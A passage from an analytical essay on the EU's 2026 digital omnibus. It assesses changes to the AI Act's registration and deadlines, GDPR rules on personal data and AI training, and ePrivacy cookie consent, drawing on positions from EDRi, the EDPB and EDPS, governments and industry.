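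The EU's data protection authorities had reached a similar conclusion in January. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the two bodies supported the general aim of reducing paperwork but wanted to keep the registration. Without it, they said, companies would have an incentive to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". They also thought employers and other buyers needed the entries to check a tool before using it.

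The Commission's proposal is reasonable in that a tool that only converts file formats is harmless, and it seems odd to list it in a database for high-risk systems. But only the company has judged the tool harmless, and registering it costs very little. The Commission estimated that registration takes at most two and a half hours and costs €100 per company. With at most 1,485 companies affected, the proposal would have saved no more than €148,500 a year. Over three years, that is less than 0.01 per cent of the €5 billion the Commission expected from its two proposals.

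Parliament and the Council both restored the registration in the positions they adopted in March, which largely settled the question before the April letter. But both positions left out some of the information. So does the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which keeps Article 49(2) but deletes the summary of reasons and the list of countries from the entry.

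In the entry for the CV tool, the company must still state which condition it relies on, for example that the tool only does preparatory work. EDRi therefore slightly overstates the change when it says that the reasons for the exemption disappear. But outsiders will no longer see why the company believes that recruiters look beyond the marked CVs. An equality group in Poland will not be able to tell from the entry whether the company sells the tool there.

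In the recitals, the lawmakers call registration "crucial" for public accountability and say that the shorter entry is more proportionate. The shorter entry seems to save companies little work. A company knows where it sells its product and must write the full assessment anyway, so it could add a short summary in minutes. The EDPB and EDPS had considered the risk to a company's reputation a useful check on careless exemptions, and the shorter entry weakens that check.

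The missing information could matter to an applicant who suspects discrimination. In *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) explain that once an applicant establishes a preliminary case, equality law requires the employer to prove that it did not discriminate. They argue that the AI Act's registration and documentation duties can help where an algorithm's workings are hidden. However, the applicant first has to know which tool the employer used, and the Act does not require the employer to tell her about a tool that is exempt from the high-risk rules.

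Migrants and suspects gain less from the database because systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a section that only the Commission and certain authorities can access. The 2024 Act already contained this restriction. The registration that EDRi defended is therefore public for hiring or credit scoring systems, but not for much of the AI that police and border guards use.

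### Sixteen more months for Annex III systems

| | 2024 AI Act | Final omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring, schools and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The new dates are the latest start dates that the Commission had proposed. Under its plan, once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, the duties would have started six months later for Annex III systems and twelve months later for Annex I systems. The EDPB and EDPS doubted that a movable deadline would give companies legal certainty. Fixed dates solve that problem, but the duties will not start earlier even if the standards are ready sooner.

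The Commission and the lawmakers justified the delay mainly on the grounds that technical standards were missing. The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk CV tool to train it on sufficiently representative data and to look for bias. It does not specify how many CVs from older women are enough, or how large a difference in rejection rates is acceptable. A standard can set out methods for answering such questions, and a company that follows a recognised standard can presume that it meets the duties the standard covers. Without one, the company can still comply, but it risks testing its tool in a way that an authority later finds inadequate. Some countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

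EDRi argues that the EU should have provided guidance, money and staff instead of changing the law. It says companies have to prepare either way, while the delay leaves people without the Act's full safeguards at work, in schools and at the border. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective", but they were concerned about fundamental rights and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

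Lawmakers did not follow that suggestion, although it would have met much of EDRi's objection while still taking account of the lack of standards. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk tool, or to put a competent person in charge of it. The omnibus postpones these duties along with those on data and testing. It does not formally postpone the registration duty in Article 49, but registration will probably have to wait too, because it depends on the rules for classifying systems, which now apply only from December 2027.

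The delay also enlarges an existing exemption for older systems. If the company first sells its CV tool in November 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply to it unless the company later significantly changes its design. Because the exemption covers the model of the product, not just the copies already sold, the company could sell the same tool to new employers in 2030 without meeting the duties. The EDPB and EDPS objected to an exemption for older systems in 2021, and noted in January that the later date would let more systems benefit.

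EDRi's best argument against the delay is that the protections may never apply to systems launched before the deadline. Those systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. This incentive has limits, since a company that never updates its software may lose customers. Public authorities also benefit less from the exemption, because systems intended for them must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. AI in the EU's large border and migration databases has until the end of 2030, a deadline the omnibus did not change.

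Applicants still have some protection in the meantime. The GDPR, equality law and the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work all apply to hiring software. Other parts of the Act started on time in August 2026. Bergt (2026), in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*, reports that these include the duty to disclose chatbots. An applicant whose first interview is with a chatbot should therefore be told so, even though the employer does not yet have to meet the high-risk duties.

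### Staff training, sensitive data and sexual images

The Commission wanted to remove companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and instead require itself and the member states to encourage training. The final law still requires companies to take measures that support their employees' understanding, but does not require them to guarantee any particular level. This duty is weaker than EDRi and the data protection authorities wanted, but stronger than the Commission's proposal. Companies will therefore probably save less than the €0.67 billion the Commission estimated for this change.

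The rules on sensitive data involve a conflict between privacy and equal treatment. To find out whether a CV tool rejects applicants from an ethnic minority more often, its developer may need to know the applicants' ethnicity. The 2024 Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data if doing so was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Commission proposed to extend this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and to require only that the use be "necessary".

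The EDPB and EDPS supported a wider permission in principle, but wanted it limited to serious cases where using the data is strictly necessary. Lawmakers restored the strict necessity test and limited the new permission to bias likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. Companies must first show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They may not pass the sensitive data on and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

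EDRi still fears that the change will normalise the use of sensitive data in AI. The conditions address much of that concern, but they will be hard to enforce for systems outside the high-risk rules. A company that has exempted its CV tool from those rules may now hold data on applicants' ethnicity while authorities know little about how the tool works. The permission took effect in July 2026, well before the duty to check high-risk systems for bias, because lawmakers reasoned that developers need the data to prepare.

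The omnibus adds protection in one area by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Companies may not sell systems intended for this purpose. They also may not sell general image generators that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, unless the generators have adequate safeguards. A business or authority that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it does so in order to make such material. The AI Act's duties for users do not cover purely private use, so making such an image at home is a matter for criminal law.

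EDRi agrees that the harm is severe but criticises the ban. It says lawmakers should have used the Act's annual review of prohibited practices, and that vague wording could lead companies to block lawful material, including sex workers' content and information about sexual health. The final text reduces this risk by excluding consensual images, medical uses and unrealistic drawings, although cautious companies may still block too much. EDRi is more convincing when it says lawmakers were selective, since they added this ban to a supposedly technical law but left police and border authorities free to use emotion recognition.

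### Which demands the lawmakers met

The final law changes how equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights get documents from companies. Under the 2024 Act, an equality body investigating a CV tool could ask the company directly for the documents that the Act requires. It must now ask the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, which must obtain them without undue delay if necessary. The equality body can still ask the company directly where other laws allow it. The EDPB and EDPS wanted the law to state that the market surveillance authority should only pass requests on, not judge whether they were necessary. The final text does not include this, so disputes over necessity could slow investigations.

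Lawmakers also kept the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the German government had wanted to abolish. Public authorities and some companies must carry it out before they use certain high-risk systems. They may now refer to sections of their data protection assessment that cover the same points. EDRi accepts that this can avoid duplicate work, but fears that some will treat the data protection assessment as sufficient. That could leave out harms unrelated to personal data, such as when a welfare system makes decisions difficult to challenge.

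The omnibus lets companies with fewer than 750 employees use some of the simpler paperwork previously reserved for smaller firms. EDRi and the data protection authorities objected that a company's size is a poor measure of the harm its AI can do. For example, a firm with 600 employees could sell a tool that screens the CVs of millions of job applicants.

| What EDRi and its allies wanted | Final law | Result |
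|---|---|---|
| Rejection of the omnibus | Adopted | Lost |
| Full registration of exempted systems | Registration with less information | Partly met |
| High-risk duties on the original dates | Delays of 16 and 12 months | Lost |
| Direct access to documents for rights bodies | Access through another authority | Partly met |
| No transfer of Annex I product laws | Only machinery moves | Partly met |
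| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Kept, with cross-references | Met |
| The existing duty on staff training | A weaker duty | Partly met |
| No simpler paperwork for larger firms | Extended to firms with up to 749 employees | Lost |

The lawmakers say the changes do not reduce protection. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval and begins with the ban on sexual deepfakes. EDRi and eight other groups call the law a rollback and dismiss the improvements made during negotiations as "limited damage control".

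The lawmakers' claim is hard to defend for Annex III systems, because applicants and asylum seekers must wait 16 months longer for the same safeguards and may never get them for some older systems. But EDRi gives the final text too little credit, because lawmakers reversed or softened several of the Commission's proposals and most of the remaining changes leave the high-risk duties intact.

In June 2026, EDRi still urged Parliament to vote against the deal. If Parliament had done so, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August, before companies had the standards and every country had an authority ready to enforce the duties. Applicants would have gained their rights sooner, and the exemption for older CV tools would have covered fewer products, but enforcement would probably have been weak in the first year. The new ban on sexual images would also have needed a separate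 law.

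## What counts as personal data, and using it to train AI

Domínguez de Olazábal warns that "simplification" reopens protections for personal data, referring to the data omnibus. In November 2025 the Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data and adding a clause to support using such data for AI without consent. The governments removed both from their drafts in early 2026. By October they had restored the AI clause and part of the new definition's intended effect, but Parliament had not yet taken a position.

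### Whose ability to identify a person counts

The GDPR applies to data about people who can be identified. To decide whether someone can be, a company must consider all the means that it or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and technology involved. Many companies pseudonymise data by replacing names with codes and keeping the list that links the two in a separate place. This makes a leak less harmful, but anyone with the list can still look up who each code refers to.

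Lawyers have long disagreed about whether coded data is personal data for a company that does not hold the list matching codes to people. Some say it is personal for everyone as long as someone can identify the people in it. Others take the relative approach, under which the data is personal only for holders who can identify those people.

The Commission chose the relative approach. Under its proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another company has them. The proposed recital, in the Council of the EU's files, adds that if the company passes the information to others who can identify the person, it becomes personal data "only for those third parties". The Commission also wanted a new Article 41a to let it set criteria for when coded data stops being personal.

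### What the Court decided in EDPS v SRB

The Commission said the new definition clarifies rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The most important recent ruling is *EDPS v SRB*, of 4 September 2025.

The case began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte might receive their comments. The EDPS agreed, and the SRB took the matter to court.

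The Court held that coded data is not always personal data for everyone. If Deloitte could not find out who had written a comment, the comment might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the SRB had the list of names, so it still had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The Commission's definition follows the Court in that the same record can be personal data for one holder and not for another. It departs from the Court when a company gives data to someone who can identify the person. In the SRB judgment, the Court relied on an earlier ruling about vehicle identification numbers, under which such data is personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the company that provides it. Under the Commission's recital, it would be personal only for the recipient.

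In its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), EDRi argues that the judgment dealt with very specific facts and cannot support a general redefinition of personal data. This understates the case law a little, because in a 2016 case about visitors' IP addresses the Court had already considered what a particular website operator could find out. But EDRi is right that the Commission's rule is wider than the judgment.

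### A weather app sells its location records

Suppose a weather app records a phone's location every hour, along with its advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the device. The app's owner has no names or email addresses, but sells the records to an advertising company whose database stores the same identifiers alongside email addresses from online shops.

Under the Court's rulings, the data sold is personal data for both companies, so the app's owner needs a legal ground for the sale, must tell users about it and must deal with their objections. Under the Commission's definition, the owner could argue that it cannot identify anyone and that the GDPR therefore does not apply to it. The advertising company would still have all its duties, but users would struggle to exercise their rights against a company they had never heard of.

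The owner might lose that argument. Singling someone out can count as identification even without a name, and hourly locations soon show where a phone is kept overnight. Similarly, the shop in Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati's article is arguably already identifying a returning customer if it uses the code "User123" to recognise her. But the shop would still be the first to judge whether the code identifies her.

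The relative approach also makes sense in some cases. For example, the app's owner could make the locations less exact and send the coded records to a university that studies heatwaves. If the university has no realistic way to identify anyone, applying the whole GDPR to its copy would create paperwork and do little for users' privacy.

### Whether the new definition would make the law clearer

The Federation of German Industries, BDI (2026), said the change to the definition of personal data would make it clearer to companies when data is anonymous, without lowering protection. In *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, the law firm Noerr also considered the relative approach right in principle. Anna Flanagan of Pinsent Masons thought it could be a "game-changer" for businesses that hold coded data, including cloud providers and AI developers.

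The data protection authorities expected the revised definition to create more uncertainty. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes the joint opinion of the EDPB and EDPS, who wanted the definition to state what personal data is, "instead of what it is not". They also objected to Article 41a because it would in effect let the Commission decide where data protection law applies. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the changes would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Czech government wanted a test of who is identifiable that was more precise and did less harm to legal certainty.

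The Commission's definition would probably make a company's position clearer to the company itself but less clear to outsiders. The status of data could also change even if the data stayed the same. If the weather app's owner bought an online shop with a customer database, its old location records could immediately become personal data. An authority would have to study a company's databases and contracts to know whether it had any power over the company. Case law already causes some of this difficulty, but the Commission's definition would extend it to companies that sell data to others who can identify people.

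EDRi also points out that many other EU laws rely on the GDPR's definition of personal data. Changing it to help AI developers and data analysts could therefore narrow the scope of laws that nobody had examined with that change in mind.

### How legitimate interest works for an AI developer

The Commission's other major change was Article 88c, a new GDPR clause on legitimate interest. A company that relies on this legal ground must meet three conditions. It must have a lawful interest, which can be commercial. It must need the personal data, so it cannot use it if anonymous or artificial data would work as well. And the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

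A start-up in Brno might want to train a Czech-language customer service chatbot on posts from public web forums. Building a product is a lawful interest. The start-up can argue that it needs real conversations, but it does not need usernames and should remove them. Whether it meets the third condition depends on the forum. People who complained about washing machines in 2012 did not expect their posts to be used to train a chatbot, though the harm to them is probably small. Using posts by teenagers with eating disorders would weigh heavily against the start-up.

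The start-up must also tell people what it is doing, usually through a public notice if it cannot contact them. Anyone can object for reasons related to their own situation, and the start-up must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

Article 88c would have listed developing and operating AI as purposes for which a company may rely on legitimate interest. This would have settled the first condition in most cases, but the start-up would still have had to meet the other two. Under a recital, companies were to consider whether their AI benefits society, for example by removing bias or making services more accessible, which could count in their favour in the balancing test. They were also to consider people's reasonable expectations and any technical signals on a website that restrict AI training.

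The Commission's clause offered people one protection they don't have now, an unconditional right to object. A forum user could have refused without giving a reason. But she would first have had to know that her posts were in the training data, and objecting would have been of little use once the start-up had trained the model, because it is hard to remove one person's posts from a trained model.

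Article 88c would have changed less than either side suggests. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal commentary published in June, points out that companies can already rely on legitimate interest for AI and must still assess each case. Data protection authorities have confirmed this, and in May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts. The clause would mainly have reduced the risk that another court or authority decides differently.

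### The arguments over Article 88c

That risk is the best argument for the clause. The Brno start-up has to choose its training data before it knows how authorities in other countries will judge the choice, and a mistake could force it to discard a model. The clause could also help industry, since a maker of forklift brakes, for example, needs pictures of people in warehouses, and those pictures are often personal data.

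The Commission's text would have done less to create a single European rule. It made an exception where EU or national law explicitly requires consent, so the start-up could still have faced different rules in different countries. Authorities would also have kept interpreting the balancing test separately, although the EDPB coordinates them.

The German data protection authorities also wanted a clearer legal basis for AI, but with more safeguards than the Commission proposed. Their chair, Meike Kamp, said the proposals had "not been thought through properly" and would create new legal uncertainties, according to MLex's *Tighter rules for AI are needed in EU's Digital Omnibus* (2025). White reports that Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, argued that the Commission's changes would create more issues than they simplified.

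Some German lawyers went further and called the clause an "unlimited special legal zone" for AI. "Unlimited" is an exaggeration, because the balancing test and the rest of the GDPR would still apply. But "special" is fair, because the clause would treat AI differently from other software. It covers operating AI as well as training it, so an employer that analyses staff emails with an AI tool could cite it, while one that uses ordinary software could not, even though the privacy risk may be the same.

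Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, considers the change a gift to American technology companies. Like the Jacques Delors Centre, noyb argues that these companies would gain most because they have more data and money than European ones. This is probably right for general-purpose chatbots, but it is less convincing for specialised products, where a European hospital supplier or machine maker may have data that Google and Meta lack.

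### Health details in a training set

Legitimate interest is not enough for sensitive data. The GDPR bars companies from using information on health, religion, political opinions and similar matters unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. This is a problem for the Brno start-up even if it avoids medical forums. Someone complaining about a late delivery may mention that she was in chemotherapy that week, and the start-up cannot be sure of finding every such remark among millions of posts.

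The Commission therefore proposed an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set or a model although the developer does not need it. The developer must first take effective steps to avoid collecting such data and remove any that it finds. If removal would take disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, the developer may leave the data there but must prevent the model from using it in answers or revealing it. A company that needs sensitive data for its product, such as the maker of a diagnostic tool, could not use this exception. The exception also does not replace the separate permission in the AI omnibus to use sensitive data to correct bias.

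The governments kept the exception but limited it to "incidental and residual" data, as explained in the Council of the EU's note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the October text says a developer that finds such data must delete it, and may keep it under protection only if deletion is technically impossible.

Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati object that sensitive data would stay in use just because it is hard to remove. Their objection is strong against the Commission's test of disproportionate effort, since a company can make removal harder by not checking its data until after training. The governments' test is stricter. Some exception is probably unavoidable, though, because any model trained on a lot of web text will contain some health information, and a complete ban would mean its developer was always breaking the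 law.

### When a machine refuses a loan

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law permits them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

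The dispute is over the word "necessary". A bank's algorithm might refuse an online loan application in seconds that an employee could have refused the next day. On a strict reading, automation is convenient here but not necessary. The Commission proposed that an automated decision could count as necessary for the contract even if a human could have made it. It also wanted to turn the article from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which companies may make them.

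The governments' first draft left this change out, which EDRi welcomed in its 17 March article *The Digital Omnibus*. The April draft kept the general prohibition but restored part of the change by putting the Commission's reading of "necessary" into a recital, which guides courts but does not bind them as an article of the law would. The bank would have a better argument for automating its loan decisions, but the applicant could still ask for a human review.

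Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati fear that such reviews will become a formality. That can already happen under present law if the employee just confirms the algorithm's decision. A looser reading of "necessary" would make the problem more common, because the review would be the only contact with a person for more applicants.

### Smaller changes to people's rights

Companies must currently report a data breach to the authority within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Cornelißen writes that the October text would require a report only if the risk is high, and would allow 96 hours. Businesses would save time on minor incidents, such as an email with a customer's address sent to the wrong colleague. Authorities would learn less about companies that have many small breaches.

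The Commission also wanted to make it easier to refuse people who request a copy of their data for purposes other than data protection. Pinsent Masons' Anne-Sophie Mouren expected employers to welcome this, because employees often make such requests in disputes over dismissal. But an employee who seeks evidence for a court case may have a good reason to see her file. Some governments wanted to let companies refuse whenever they had reasonable grounds to suspect abuse. The Cypriot presidency rejected this in June because it would affect people's rights and did not match the Court's latest rulings.

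### How the AI clause disappeared and came back

Cyprus chaired the Council's negotiations in the first half of 2026. Its first draft, of 20 February, deleted both the new definition and Article 41a, and Agence Europe headlined its report *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. The same day, the presidency asked governments for their views on Article 88c in another Council of the EU note titled *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Several were still undecided. In March they still had "persistent concerns" about special rules for AI, according to *EU countries flag simplification concerns over e-privacy, AI carveouts* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026).

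The second draft, of 15 April, removed Article 88c as well. The presidency explained that the clause added nothing because authorities already accepted legitimate interest as a legal ground for AI. Several governments also thought the GDPR should treat all technologies alike and not favour one legal ground over the others. An unconditional right to object might be hard to apply in practice, given how developers build models. Agence Europe's headline this time was *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

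That was wrong, because removing the clause would not have stopped companies from relying on legitimate interest under the existing rules, and the governments soon reopened the question. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* that a draft of 21 May again mentioned legitimate interest for AI. The presidency explained in a note of 11 June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), that the mention was now in a recital.

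The same note sets out the compromise on pseudonymised (coded) data. The presidency accepted that a relative definition could spare companies some duties, but thought it would make protection depend on how each company was organised and make supervision much harder. It kept the existing definition and proposed a separate article on pseudonymisation, based on the SRB judgment. The EDPB, instead of the Commission, would give an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying someone. The presidency also acknowledged that the lack of an impact assessment had made the talks more difficult.

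Business groups thought that too little of the Commission's proposal had survived. In SPCR's *Joint Business Statement* (2026), eleven national federations, including those of Germany, France, Italy and the Czech Republic, called on governments to "Stop the Council Compromise". *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, objected that much of the reform had moved into recitals and guidance from the EDPB. This criticism has some force, because the authorities that enforce the GDPR would also advise on its scope. But the Commission is a worse choice for the task because it is a political body with its own plans for AI. Courts can also overrule the EDPB's reading.

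### The leaked Irish paper

Ireland took over the presidency in July. In September Politico published leaked documents in which the Irish presidency proposed moving the AI clause from the recital back into the GDPR itself, as Article 88bis. On 21 September noyb put the draft online and called it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Schrems also warned of what The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) called a data "land grab".

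noyb emphasised that most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland. This gives Ireland an economic interest in the outcome, but a presidency cannot change the Council's position without broad support from other governments. Germany, for one, wanted more. According to noyb's *KI* (2026), its comments on the draft asked for limits on people's rights to obtain information from AI companies and to have false data corrected. Correcting a fact inside a trained model is technically difficult, but for someone whom a chatbot falsely describes as a criminal, that right may matter more than the legal ground for training.

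The governments agreed their position on 21 October and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany did so because it thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly, disliked parts of the cookie rules and had wanted an impact assessment, not to defend privacy. noyb is therefore right that Germany supported the AI clause, even though Germany opposed the position as a whole.

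Under Article 88bis, companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. noyb says this would make such use automatically lawful and let AI companies' profits typically outweigh people's rights. Cornelißen argues that a company must still weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, because Article 88bis refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest. His reading fits the clause better, but noyb's prediction could still come true if companies treat the new article as permission and authorities rarely check their assessments.

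noyb has a stronger point about safeguards. The governments added references to the right to object and to companies' general duty to comply with the GDPR, both of which apply anyway. The right in question is the ordinary one, under which people give reasons and a company can sometimes refuse. On this point the governments' text protects the forum user less than the Commission's did.

The new article on coded data, now Article 25a, adds the main point of the SRB judgment to the GDPR. Coded data is not personal for a recipient that cannot identify anyone, such as the university with the weather records. But if the university passes the records to an advertising company that can identify people, the GDPR applies again. Companies that process data on another's behalf, such as cloud providers, always remain under the GDPR. The article is much closer to the Court's position than the Commission's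 definition was, and it removes most of the advantage the app's owner could have gained.

### Which proposals survived

| Commission proposal | Position after the October agreement |
|---|---|
| Relative definition of personal data | Dropped by governments |
| Commission power to set criteria for coded data | Dropped; the EDPB would give guidance |
| New rule on coded data passed to others | Added by governments as Article 25a |
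| Legitimate interest for AI | Alive as Article 88bis |
| Unconditional right to object to AI use | Replaced by the ordinary right |
| Exception for sensitive data left in AI | Alive, with stricter conditions |
| Wider scope for automated decisions | Reduced to a recital in the April draft |
| Fewer reports of data breaches | Alive |

When Domínguez de Olazábal spoke to ČTK in April, the governments had already deleted the new definition of personal data, and their latest draft also left out Article 88c, the AI clause. That clause returned within months, which justified her warning. However, the governments have so far kept the existing definition, which matters to far more companies and people than the rules on AI training.

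Parliament could still change any of this. Rijo (2026) noted in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had no position when the governments agreed theirs, and Rudl expects one in February 2027. Parliament could try to restore the unconditional right to object, remove Article 88bis or revive the Commission's definition, which business groups still want. Trilogues can begin only after Parliament votes on its position. They took six weeks for the AI omnibus, but lawmakers have no deadline to finish the data omnibus. Until a new law applies, the start-up in Brno must justify its training data under the current GDPR.

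## Confidentiality of communications and access to people's devices

Domínguez de Olazábal also told ČTK that "simplification" reopens protections for confidential communications. The data omnibus would change the ePrivacy Directive's rule on what websites and apps may store or read on people's phones and computers. It would leave the EU's ban on intercepting calls and messages, which is in the same article, unchanged. Her warning is therefore accurate for devices but overstated if she meant messages in transit.

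### Why messages have their own protection

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights treats privacy and data protection as separate rights. Article 7 protects private and family life, the home and communications, and Article 8 protects personal data. The ePrivacy Directive aims to respect both, according to the recitals in Osborne Clarke's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications and the digital Omnibus* (2025), a copy of the law with the Commission's changes marked.

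The two rights overlap, but a message can need protection even if it contains no personal data. Suppose two engineering firms email each other drawings and prices for a joint bid. The GDPR does not cover the drawings, but a network operator that read them and told a competitor could ruin the bid. The Directive protects the firms because it covers companies as well as people.

Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen (2019), in *The Right to Communications Confidentiality in Europe*, traced the right to confidential communications back to the secrecy of posted letters. They found that it protects freedom of expression and trust in communication services as well as privacy. People have to hand their messages to a company that could read them, and an official might not write to a journalist if she suspects the company reads her messages. They concluded that the EU needs separate rules on confidentiality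 alongside the GDPR.

They wrote while the EU was negotiating an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the Directive. The Commission had proposed the regulation in January 2017, but Parliament and the governments never agreed on a text, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), the Civil Liberties Union for Europe called the regulation a "much-needed update". Nine months after the announcement, the Commission used the data omnibus to propose changes to the Directive's rule on devices.

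### Messages in transit and information on a phone

Article 5(1) of the Directive bans the interception of communications and their traffic data, such as who called whom, when and for how long. Traffic data can reveal a lot even without the content, as with a long call to a cancer clinic. Under Article 6, a provider must delete or anonymise this data once it has carried the call or message, but it may keep what it needs for billing while the customer can still dispute the bill.

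Article 5(3), the rule behind cookie banners, protects devices, which the recitals describe as part of the user's "private sphere". It has required consent since a 2009 amendment. The rule applies at the moment of access, so nobody has to decide first whether the information is personal.

The data omnibus would change Article 5(3) but not Articles 5(1) or 6. A separate proposal would extend an exception from Articles 5(1) and 6(1) that lets messaging services search messages for child sexual abuse material. On 2 July 2026 the Council adopted its position on extending the exception until April 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted its position at first reading to extend Regulation 2021/1232*. The proposal is not part of the simplification package, so it does not support what Domínguez de Olazábal said about "simplification".

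It is still reasonable for the reply to link devices with confidential communications. Under the recitals, the transmission of an email ends when the recipient collects it. After that, Article 5(3) and the GDPR are the main protection against an app that reads the email on the recipient's phone. If the recipient uses an encrypted messenger, an outsider can usually read the messages only on the recipient's phone or the sender's.

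### What would move to the GDPR

The Commission would add one sentence to Article 5(3) so that it no longer applies if the user is an individual and the information on the device "constitutes or leads to the processing of personal data". A new Article 88a in the GDPR would apply instead. Article 5(3) would still cover non-personal information, such as technical readings from a connected machine that reveal nothing about a person.

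Consent would remain the normal condition for access under Article 88a. EU or national law could also permit access for reasons of public interest, as EDRi's *Why the Digital Omnibus puts GDPR and ePrivacy at risk* (2025) explains, and companies would not need consent for four purposes:

- transmitting a communication
- providing a service the user has asked for
- measuring their own audience with aggregated data
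- keeping the service or the device secure

The Directive already exempts transmission and services the user has requested, so the main additions are audience measurement and security. A company that relied on one of these exemptions could keep using the data for the same purpose without another legal ground.

Article 88a would also require websites to let people refuse consent with one click. After a refusal, a site could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months.

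Article 88b would let people set their consent choice once in the browser, which would send it to each site automatically. According to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*, people could grant or refuse consent this way, whereas EDRi reads the proposal as automating only refusal. Websites would have to respect these browser signals after 24 months, but browser makers would have up to 48 months to offer them. News publishers and other media services would be exempt and could still ask each reader directly.

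### One visit to a news site

Suppose a woman opens a newspaper's website on her phone and does not want anyone to track her. The table compares the current rule with the Commission's proposal and the position the governments agreed in October 2026.

| What happens | Current rule | Commission proposal | Governments' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site keeps her logged in | No consent | No consent | No consent |
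| The site counts its own readers | Consent in most countries | No consent if aggregated | No consent if anonymous and aggregated |
| The site protects itself from attacks | Consent unless strictly necessary | No consent | No consent |
| The site measures adverts matched only to the article | Consent | Consent | No consent |
| Advertising companies follow her to other sites | Consent | Consent | Consent |
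| Her browser signals a refusal | Not binding | Not binding on news sites | Not binding |
| The site asks again after she refuses | No fixed wait | Six months | Four months |

The Commission's proposal would make the most difference to a site that only counts its readers, because it could drop its consent banner. A newspaper that earns money from targeted advertising would still need one.

EDRi gives the example of a news page that loads dozens of trackers although the reader's browser has refused them. The media exemption alone would not allow this, because the newspaper could ignore the browser's refusal but would still have to ask the reader for consent. EDRi is right, though, that she would keep seeing consent banners, or a choice between paying and accepting tracking, on news sites, where tracking is often heaviest.

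EDRi also warned that the proposal could legalise the trade in phone location data "under legitimate interest". But legitimate interest is not one of the grounds for access that EDRi lists, and a weather app would still need consent to read someone's location in order to sell it. EDRi's warning fits an industry statement published by BSA in May 2026 much better than it fits the Commission's text. That statement asked governments to let cookies rely on any of the GDPR's legal grounds, including legitimate interest.

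### Why the Commission and the telecoms industry wanted a change

The most familiar argument for reform concerns cookie banners. People see so many that they often click without reading, so their consent means little. EDPB and EDPS (2026) strongly supported tackling this problem and welcomed the limited new exemptions. Their support is more credible because they opposed other parts of the proposal.

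According to Kennedys, the Commission also said that countries enforced Article 5(3) differently. Under the GDPR, a company active in several countries can deal mainly with one lead authority, but the Directive has no such system. The two laws also overlap, since the Directive covers placing a tracking cookie on a phone and the GDPR covers what happens to the personal data the cookie collects.

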